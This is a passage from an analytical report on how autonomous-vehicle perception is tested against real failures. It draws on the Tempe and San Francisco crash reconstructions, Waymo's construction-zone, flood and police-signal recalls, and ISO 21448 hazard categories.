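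Liu and colleagues also found that performance held up in fog when visibility was 300 or 150 metres but dropped sharply at 50 metres. A test that went no lower than 150 metres would have missed the drop. Fifty metres is also about the distance a car needs to stop from 30 miles an hour on the wet road in the NIST example.

### Where the dirt falls on the lens

Most of these benchmarks disturb the whole image, so their results don't separate the effect of a generally poor picture from that of hiding the one object that matters. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, separated the two by placing artificial lens dirt over a pedestrian or vehicle in the car's path, then comparing this with dirt elsewhere in the same image. They tested planners that turn camera images and an instruction directly into a planned path.

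Across 688 recorded scenes, dirt over the hazard raised the share of one planner's paths that led to a collision from 16.1% to 20.9%. With the same amount of dirt elsewhere in the image, the share was 16.9%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. In 92% of the scenes where only the dirt over the hazard caused a collision, the planner's path went further than it did with a clean image. Another planner slowed down when dirt covered the hazard, as a careful driver would.

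Guo and Song checked planned paths against recordings and did not run a closed-loop test, but their comparison is a useful model for the stop sign tests. Parking the ambulance just as close to the junction without covering the sign would show how much of the delay comes from blocking the sign and how much from having another large vehicle in the scene.

Guo and Song also tested sudden glare that affected only the latest image. With three clean images from the previous second and a half still available, the collision rate barely changed, at 16.6%. When the glare covered the hazard in all four images, the rate rose to 20.9%. As with the missed stop signs, the effect depended on how long the disturbance lasted.

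### Artificial fog and real fog

The value of all these tests depends on whether artificial weather affects software the way real weather does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's average score over 15 artificial disturbances with its score on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. The correlation was 0.759, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other.

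The correlation between performance in artificial and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial changes in brightness and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Fog and low light are also the conditions that Vassilev and colleagues found most damaging. CARLA creates its fog differently, so these correlations don't apply to it directly, but they are a strong reason to repeat the NIST scenarios in real fog.

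Testing in real fog is difficult because real test collections are small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes one, Foggy Driving, that contains just 101 images. *FogDrive* (2026) offers a much more controlled alternative, a CARLA dataset with three calibrated fog densities, but advises users to validate any result on real measurements.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, first tested 72 artificial disturbances on recorded data. They then added those that ran fast enough to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself past parked cars on a real street at 20 kilometres an hour.

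Results on the recordings did not reliably predict how the car would perform on the street. Randomly removing lidar points eliminated about a quarter of the detections on average, but the car completed the route at every strength. Another type of lidar noise left 96% of the detections intact, yet the car failed at every strength. During some drives, parked cars briefly disappeared from the software's output, which may have disrupted the planner. This supports the NIST team's decision to require detection to be stable as well as early. The team made only 119 such drives, spread over dozens of disturbances and several strengths, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

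Artificial weather was more useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the car's camera-based steering model on a mixture of clean and disturbed images. On the same street, the retrained model handled real raindrops, glare and mud on the windscreen better, and it drove about as well as before in normal conditions.

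## Two crashes with published reconstructions: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

All these tests can be checked against two crashes on public roads, because investigators published what the cars' software recorded in the seconds before each one. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres.

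Neither system is still in use, and the driverless taxis of 2026 have had trouble with other things, such as closed lanes and floodwater. But the crash records are detailed enough for us to ask which tests would have exposed the faults beforehand.

### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds, never labelled a pedestrian

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with a lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour at night, on a dry road with street lighting and a limit of 45. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

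| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Drove on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | Drove on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Planned to slow for a right turn |
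| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator took the wheel |

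The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor failure. The car slowed slightly before the impact, but almost entirely because its route turned right at the next junction.

### How a new label erased her movement

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the places where the software had already detected it) and an assigned goal. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane.

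Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose someone walks 1.5 metres to the right in one second. From the two positions, the software can calculate that at that speed they will be another 3 metres to the right in two more seconds, perhaps in front of the car. With only the latest position, it can't calculate any movement.

The software repeatedly changed Herzberg's label, and when it did, it usually went back to predicting that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal the software attached to it was wrong for her, so it predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. It never predicted that she would cross, and it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact only because she was already in the car's lane.

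Uber had also not programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB cites this as the reason the system never labelled her a pedestrian, but that explanation seems incomplete. The NTSB also says the software could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could predict that they would cross if the label stayed the same. The bicycle at her side may have made her harder to classify.

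Smoothing the label over time, as Apollo does, would have reduced the switching but might have settled on "vehicle". Keeping the pedestrian's tracking history whenever the label changes is a better remedy, because her sideways movement was the same however the software classified her.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

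If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that second, the software only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The delay was dangerous, but removing it would probably not have been enough to save Herzberg. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from her when the delay began. At 43.2 miles an hour, or 19.3 metres a second, a car braking at Uber's limit needs

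19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. If full braking had started instantly, the car would have reached her at about 18 miles an hour instead of 39. But under Uber's other limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full force, longer than the time left. The car would still have been doing 30 to 35 miles an hour.

A correct prediction would have helped much more. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle. Even with the slow build-up of braking, it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, not counting any system lag. The lost history therefore mattered more than the delay, although the delay removed the last chance to soften the impact.

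Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

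### The operator's part

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash and rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras inside its cars. A distracted operator was a predictable risk because, as the NTSB notes, people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it fails less often.

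Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticises NTSB for leaving the automated system's own faults out of the contributing factors. The criticism is fair of the formal list, but elsewhere in the report NTSB concludes that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from software that could not classify Herzberg or predict her path.

### San Francisco: a pedestrian thrown into the taxi's lane

The evidence on the San Francisco crash is less independent. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, does not cover the vehicles' safety. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted.

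In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the timelines from both reports and advises readers to assume that they show Cruise in the most favourable light possible. The crash times below come from this reconstruction.

The empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived.

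At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, her predicted path and the Nissan's were already consistent with a collision, but the taxi's software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan struck her 1.9 seconds later at 21.7 miles an hour. The taxi's software then dropped its track of her, and afterwards classified and tracked her only intermittently.

She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. According to Exponent, the taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking at that moment. It sent the braking command about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle in the road, and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

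Exponent's own calculation shows that a faster automated response could have prevented this collision, which Cruise calls unavoidable. A human driver could hardly have reacted in time after the pedestrian entered the lane. A car that began responding at the first collision would have had nearly three seconds to avoid hitting her.

### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

After the impact, the software had to determine which part of the car had hit something. It used the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact, when the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar. Only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was still in view, according to Exponent's report, as quoted by the car news site The Autopian. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact.

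Because of this error, the taxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop and staying put. A front wheel had already run over her. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again 0.05 seconds later, dragging her at up to 7.7 miles an hour. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

Koopman reports that a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Then one of the front wheels began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software never recognised that a person was underneath, but it treated the spinning wheel as a vehicle fault and brought the car gradually to a stop. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

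Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was a functional insufficiency, as in Tempe. Driving off at once was a separate design choice. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. The NTSB reports that after a less severe collision with a student, a Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately and a remote agent called the emergency services.

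### Which tests would have exposed the faults

The answers in this table are inferences from the reconstructions, not findings by the investigators.

| Test | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | Unlikely in its usual form | Very unlikely |
| Detection benchmark | Might show the wrong labels, but not the lost history | Might show the missed legs, but not the decision to pull over |
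| Closed-loop test with a person walking a bicycle outside a crossing | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Test of behaviour after a collision | No, because the fault came before impact | Very likely |

At Tempe, the system's label for the pedestrian changed repeatedly without an adversarial patch. If testers had used a patch to make a moving dummy's label change repeatedly, the complete driving system would probably have lost the dummy's tracking history, as it lost the pedestrian's. A contrived object could therefore have revealed this weakness, provided that it moved and the testers observed the whole car's behavior instead of scoring individual frames.

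Rearranging ordinary objects such as bins and benches, as TrashFuzz does, would not have revealed the fault by itself, because the software's prediction is correct when it discards a trash bin's history and predicts that the bin will stay still.

Uber's system might have scored well on a detection benchmark, since it detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away. A benchmark that also scored labels could have counted the labelling errors, if it included people pushing bicycles. But testers would have had to follow one moving person through tracking and prediction to find the discarded history.

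The closed-loop test would have needed to use the car's own perception. If a simulator had supplied the true label, the software would have tracked an object consistently labelled "pedestrian" and might have predicted the crossing correctly. A track test with a dummy avoids this problem, and Thatcham's recreation shows that such a test is practical. Uber already used motorised dummies to teach its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, so it could have tested the software with them too.

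The situation was also ordinary, as Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which suggests that mileage alone is a poor way to find such a fault. Earlier encounters may not have exposed it because the person crossed well ahead of the car or the operator took over.

Three weeks after the crash, Cruise said in a blog post that its simulations included people lying in various positions on the ground. The post said the company also used collision scenarios from American and European safety programmes, but that none of these contained this sequence of events. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, reproduces the post.

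A test with a person lying in the road ahead shows whether a moving car detects them and brakes. The test would have to continue after contact to expose the San Francisco fault, with a person low against the bumper or under the car, and check that the car stayed where it was. A simulator would also need to reproduce how the car's body blocks its sensors. Engineers could do a simpler version on a track by placing a dummy under a stationary car and triggering the collision software.

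Any pedestrian hit by a car may end up low on the ground in front of it, although the exact sequence of this crash, which Cruise called an "exceedingly rare event", is surely rare. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, records five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. It is uncommon for a person to be on the ground in front of a car, but the situation deserves its own test because driving off at the wrong moment can cause terrible injuries.

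Detecting the late braking before the impact would require a different test. Koopman imagines the pedestrian noticing the Nissan and running back across the taxi's lane. A closed-loop test of that movement might have shown how slowly the taxi responded to someone returning from the next lane, even if no one had foreseen the first collision.

### What the companies changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed that December. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on.

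Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, early enough to prevent the crash. Engineers had studied this one case for months, so the result doesn't establish how the software would handle other people with bicycles.

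Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour. Uber also put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Cruise lost its California driverless permits three weeks after its crash and paused driving nationwide. In November 2023, it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that, with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary after hitting the pedestrian. It also promised to add the incident and variations of it to its simulation tests.

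The recall covered how the taxis behaved after a collision, not the lost tracking or late braking before it. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

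## Recalls and investigations over closed lanes, floodwater, smoke and glare

Investigators could follow the Tempe and San Francisco crashes almost second by second. Most failures of driverless cars leave a much thinner public record, often just the recall report that a manufacturer files with NHTSA when it decides that its product has a safety defect. The report gives dates, the number of vehicles and a few sentences about what went wrong. A recall of driverless taxis usually means a software update, because the company owns the cars and can change them itself.

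A car may drive into a closed lane because its software did not detect the cones, or detected them but did not identify the lane as closed. Smoke, glare or dirt may also have impaired the sensors without the system detecting the problem.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that use the company's fifth-generation driving system and can drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. Waymo filed the report in June and amended it on 2 July. It estimates that 100% of these vehicles have the defect, as expected given their shared driving system.

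The first incidents happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that the software never detected them or that it detected them but failed to interpret them. Road crews had planned these closures, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars off the ramps even if the cameras missed every sign.

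On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a neighbouring lane and entered active roadworks. The cars very probably detected the cones, because they steered through the gaps, so testing them with a cone reshaped to evade detection would have revealed nothing about this failure.

Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second explanation means a car may correctly identify a closure and still give it too little weight. For example, a car that comes up behind debris beside a coned-off lane will move into that lane if its software rates the debris as far more dangerous than the closure, and better perception won't prevent this. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars had each problem, and it left the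 form's space for the cause empty.

Waymo's robotaxis drove through highway construction zones "at speed". The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* quotes a passenger who told CBS News, "Police in the distance and it sped up."

Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning them to freeways on 25 June. In its original filing to NHTSA, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only better performance around construction zones. According to the amended filing, the new software was meant to recognise the zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

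### Eleven more in the autumn

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. It filed one recall for closed freeway lanes and another for junctions where police direct traffic by hand.

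Accounts differ on how many vehicles these recalls cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871, while Rivers gives 4,488. The June filing gave the smaller number, but it covered only the fifth-generation system. The November recalls also cover the sixth generation, so 4,488 is almost certainly right.

Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

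These seem to be the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to 5 November, before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the recall documents.

Put in order, the record shows three rounds of corrections, each followed by new incidents:

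| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven entries between cones in the Bay Area | Left freeways, then returned with new software from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
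| 9 November | Three entries into lanes coned off for construction | Stopped freeway rides nationwide after California's ban |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED, and noted that the latest incidents came after corrective actions taken after 18 May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports that, before letting the cars return, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

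Fifteen of the 24 entries in the table happened on three days, although Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". When one car misreads a closure, the next car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, whereas most human drivers following a confused driver will not. Because of this clustering, the 24 entries represent fewer than 24 different road situations, and testers may need to reproduce only one closure from a cluster to expose the fault.

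### Why the June remedy didn't prevent them

The most likely weakness in the June remedy is that several of its protections depended on the car detecting a construction zone. The car was supposed to slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", so neither protection would take effect if it missed the zone.

If the software failed to recognise one closure in 1,000, and a separate safeguard slowed the car in nine out of ten of those cases, the car would enter at full speed once in 10,000 closures. But if the safeguard relied on the same recognition, the rate would stay at one in 1,000, and the safeguard could slow the car only if it recognised the closure after driving in. Camera and lidar fusion has the same problem when both sensors miss the same objects.

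The improved handling of planned closures can help without recognition, but only when Waymo has the right information. Road crews start early, finish late and move their cones, and a crash can close a lane unexpectedly. Waymo had already tried to improve its awareness of closures after Phoenix, and the seven Bay Area entries came a month later.

The two recalls describe slightly different problems, which may be part of the explanation. The June report concerns construction zones, while the November recall concerns closed freeway lanes, which could include lanes closed for other reasons. That difference can't explain what happened on 9 November, when the lanes were closed for construction and marked with cones. Wilkins also reports that the autumn incidents involved both generations of the driving system, while the June recall covered only the older one. Without a breakdown by generation,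 it isn't possible to tell how much the June recall's narrower coverage contributed.

The remedy may also have reduced the failure rate without eliminating failures. The June report lists 13 entries over 38 days, and the November documents list 11 over 40 days. The rate per mile would have fallen by more than half if Waymo's cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, but the remedy achieved very little if they drove about as many. Both periods run from the first listed incident to the last, which makes them a poor basis for estimating a rate. The number of closures the cars passed correctly would be much more useful, because the number of failures depends on how many closures the cars meet.

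Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" for the closed-lane problem, crediting it to the DMV but linking to the NHTSA filing. In either case, the phrase suggests that recognition was still part of the problem. It doesn't establish whether the cars failed to detect the cones or detected them but didn't recognize that they marked a closed lane. The three cars on 9 November could have detected every cone, as the seven in May probably did.

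### Police officers in the road

The DMV's ban also followed an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. According to Rivers, the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

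The car almost certainly detected the patrol vehicles, because it tried to drive round them, but it did not recognise that their movement closed the whole road. An object detector could label every patrol car correctly and still miss the closure, which is signalled by how the cars move over several seconds and by the fact that they are police cars.

Waymo's June remedy might not have helped here. It improved how cars that detected a possible construction zone responded to emergency vehicles, but a traffic break can happen on an open stretch of freeway without cones.

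The recall over hand signals involved a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a Waymo car that followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the car recognised the officer's signal at first but stopped following it when the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

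An officer's signal is harder to keep in memory than a traffic sign, because the officer can change it at any time. A cautious system could keep obeying a stop signal until the officer visibly cancels it, but stop relying on a go signal once the officer is out of view. A test using thousands of single images of officers would still miss this fault, because it appears only when the officer is hidden.

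### A flooded lane that the car had detected

Waymo's flood recall is the clearest case of cars detecting a hazard but failing to respond adequately. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo says that on faster roads its cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and "slow but not stop". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, a figure easily confused with the 3,871 in the June recall.

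*Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, an article on the car site Motor1, describes an unoccupied car in Texas that drove at reduced speed onto a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The lower speed fits Waymo's description but doesn't show how the software assessed the water. The software may have classified the water as shallow enough to cross, which would be an error of interpretation. Or it may have detected the danger and continued because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. Depth is hard to judge from a distance, since a deep flood can look much like a large puddle.

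As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April, but NHTSA noted that the company still had to describe the final remedy. The Next Web reports that an earlier software patch had failed to solve the problem.

The interim remedies for floods and closed lanes both shrink the cars' operational design domain without making them able to handle the hazard. This works well for freeways, whose locations are mapped, but less well for floods, because a storm can flood a road after a trip has begun. The car then still has to recognise the flood and stop.

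Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. These cars had evidently detected the bus, at least at first.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for fully installing the new software. The behaviour can therefore continue even after every recalled car has the update, which is a good reason to test a remedy on new variations of the scene as well as on the recordings that prompted it.

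### Smoke, glare and sensors that can't see far enough

On 20 June 2026, a vehicle operated by Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, entered a smoke-covered fire scene, which led to a recall. Smoke lowers the contrast in camera images, and its particles scatter laser pulses.

Any of the three kinds of perception failure could explain why the vehicle entered the scene. Smoke may have kept the software from detecting the fire engines and hoses. The software may have detected them but failed to infer that the street was closed. Or it may have lost much of its view and treated the missing data as empty road. Engineers often filter out lidar points caused by spray or exhaust fumes so that a car doesn't brake for them. If a filter removes smoke in the same way, the software also needs to record that the car couldn't see behind the smoke.

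To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need to know what the vehicle detected before it reached the smoke and how far it estimated it could see. If it had already tracked a fire engine, a better detector would probably not have stopped it from entering. If its estimated range stayed the same inside the smoke, it had failed to detect that its sensors were impaired.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, opened in October 2024, concerns this last kind of failure more directly. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles with Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises, and that relies on cameras without lidar. The investigation followed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond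 properly to it.

A car can have difficulty detecting that its vision is impaired. If its software misses a pedestrian in glare, as all five of the NIST team's detectors missed a stop sign, the output may be the same as for an empty road. The car therefore needs a separate measure of visibility, such as one based on image contrast or on the distance at which it can detect lane markings.

It also has to use that measure to choose its speed. If fog limits reliable detection to 40 metres, a car with a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 40 miles an hour, but not from 60. An early warning is just as important in a system with a human supervisor, because a driver can do very little with one second's notice.

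When a vehicle crashes in glare, its software may have failed to notice the glare, registered poor visibility but responded too weakly, or missed an object that it would also have missed on a clear day. Investigators need to know whether the system detected the degraded image, when it did so, and whether it slowed down or warned the driver.

In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA called failures of this kind a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The term fits Waymo's flood recall well, since the cars detected the water as intended but still drove on. But it covers failures to detect an object, to understand what it means, and to notice a sensor problem, so engineers still have to work out which one occurred.

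The next table sorts the cases by what the available accounts support. Most entries are inferences, because the accounts rarely describe what the software recorded.

| Case | Did the car detect the object? | Did it understand the meaning? | Were its sensors impaired without the system noticing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp closure signs, Phoenix | Unclear | No | Nothing suggests it |
| Cones, Bay Area in May | Very probably | Unclear, as it may have put another hazard first | Nothing suggests it |
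| Closed lanes in the autumn | Unclear | Probably not | Nothing suggests it |
| Police traffic break | Very probably | No | Nothing suggests it |
| Officer's hand signals | Yes, until something blocked the view | Yes, at first | Possibly, as it seems not to have allowed for the blocked view |
| Flooded lane | Yes | Unclear | Unlikely |
| School buses | Yes | Yes, at first | Unlikely |
| Smoke at a fire scene (Zoox) | Unclear | Unclear | Possible |
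| Glare, fog and dust (Tesla) | Unclear | Unclear | Possible, and central to the investigation |

### Set against fewer injury crashes

Despite these cases, Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

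The basic calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile / human injury crashes per mile)

A fair human crash rate is difficult to find. In an earlier peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo based the human rate on police-reported crashes from the areas where the cars operated. They excluded freeways from the comparison and counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault.

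Waymo's researchers also adjust for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. A commonly used estimate is that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the police figure by 0.68. If the 82% figure includes this correction, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74%, so an error in this assumption is unlikely to overturn the result. A more basic limitation is that Waymo analysed its own record and chose how to define a comparable driver. Outside researchers can still check much of the work, because companies must report their crashes to NHTSA.

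But the comparison measures injuries, and most of the failures described above caused none. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the statistics and nothing to the crash count.

Even if all 13 of the spring entries had injured someone, the fleet's comparison with human drivers would barely have changed. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. Adding 13 would raise the fleet's total to 207, still 81% below the human figure. So the comparison can be accurate and give almost no information about how the cars handle closed lanes.

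The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is only mildly reassuring. If each entry had a one in ten chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of no collisions in all 11. The people at risk are road workers on foot, who have little protection from a car at freeway speed. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so even 270 million miles are too few to compare fatal crash rates precisely.

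Most of Waymo's miles come from city streets, because the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The analysis, which also ends before the autumn incidents, is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people in the driving they mostly do, but much weaker evidence about freeway closures. California's order likewise bars the cars from freeways but lets them continue on city streets.

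## What official rules and consumer tests require

Official rules and consumer tests aim to catch problems like those behind the recalls before they cause failures on public roads. They also provide another way to check the claim that existing tests concentrate on adversarial objects. Research on attacks often uses patches and altered shapes, but regulators mostly ask manufacturers for evidence about ordinary driving, and the organisations that rate new cars use plain dummies.

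### How ISO 21448 sorts hazards

ISO 21448, the standard behind the terms "functional insufficiency" and "triggering condition", covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough, for example when a camera can't see through smoke. BSI, the British standards body, contrasts it with ISO 26262, which deals with system failures, such as a broken camera.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains. Smoke could fall into any of the four groups:

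| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Steam from a manhole, which the car passes safely in tests | Thick smoke that engineers know can hide a fire engine |
| **Unknown** | Smoke from a barbecue, which nobody tested but which causes no trouble | Smoke that a filter for exhaust fumes deletes, before anyone has noticed the problem |

Developers try to discover unknown hazards and then make the known ones safe. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, they need to prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

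It is much harder to prove that unknown hazards are rare. Suppose a car meets a particular hazard once in 10 million miles on average. The chance of meeting it at least once in a million test miles is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

and a 95% chance would take about 30 million miles. Developers therefore can't rely on mileage alone and have to search for triggering conditions.

### Smoke at a fire scene, step by step

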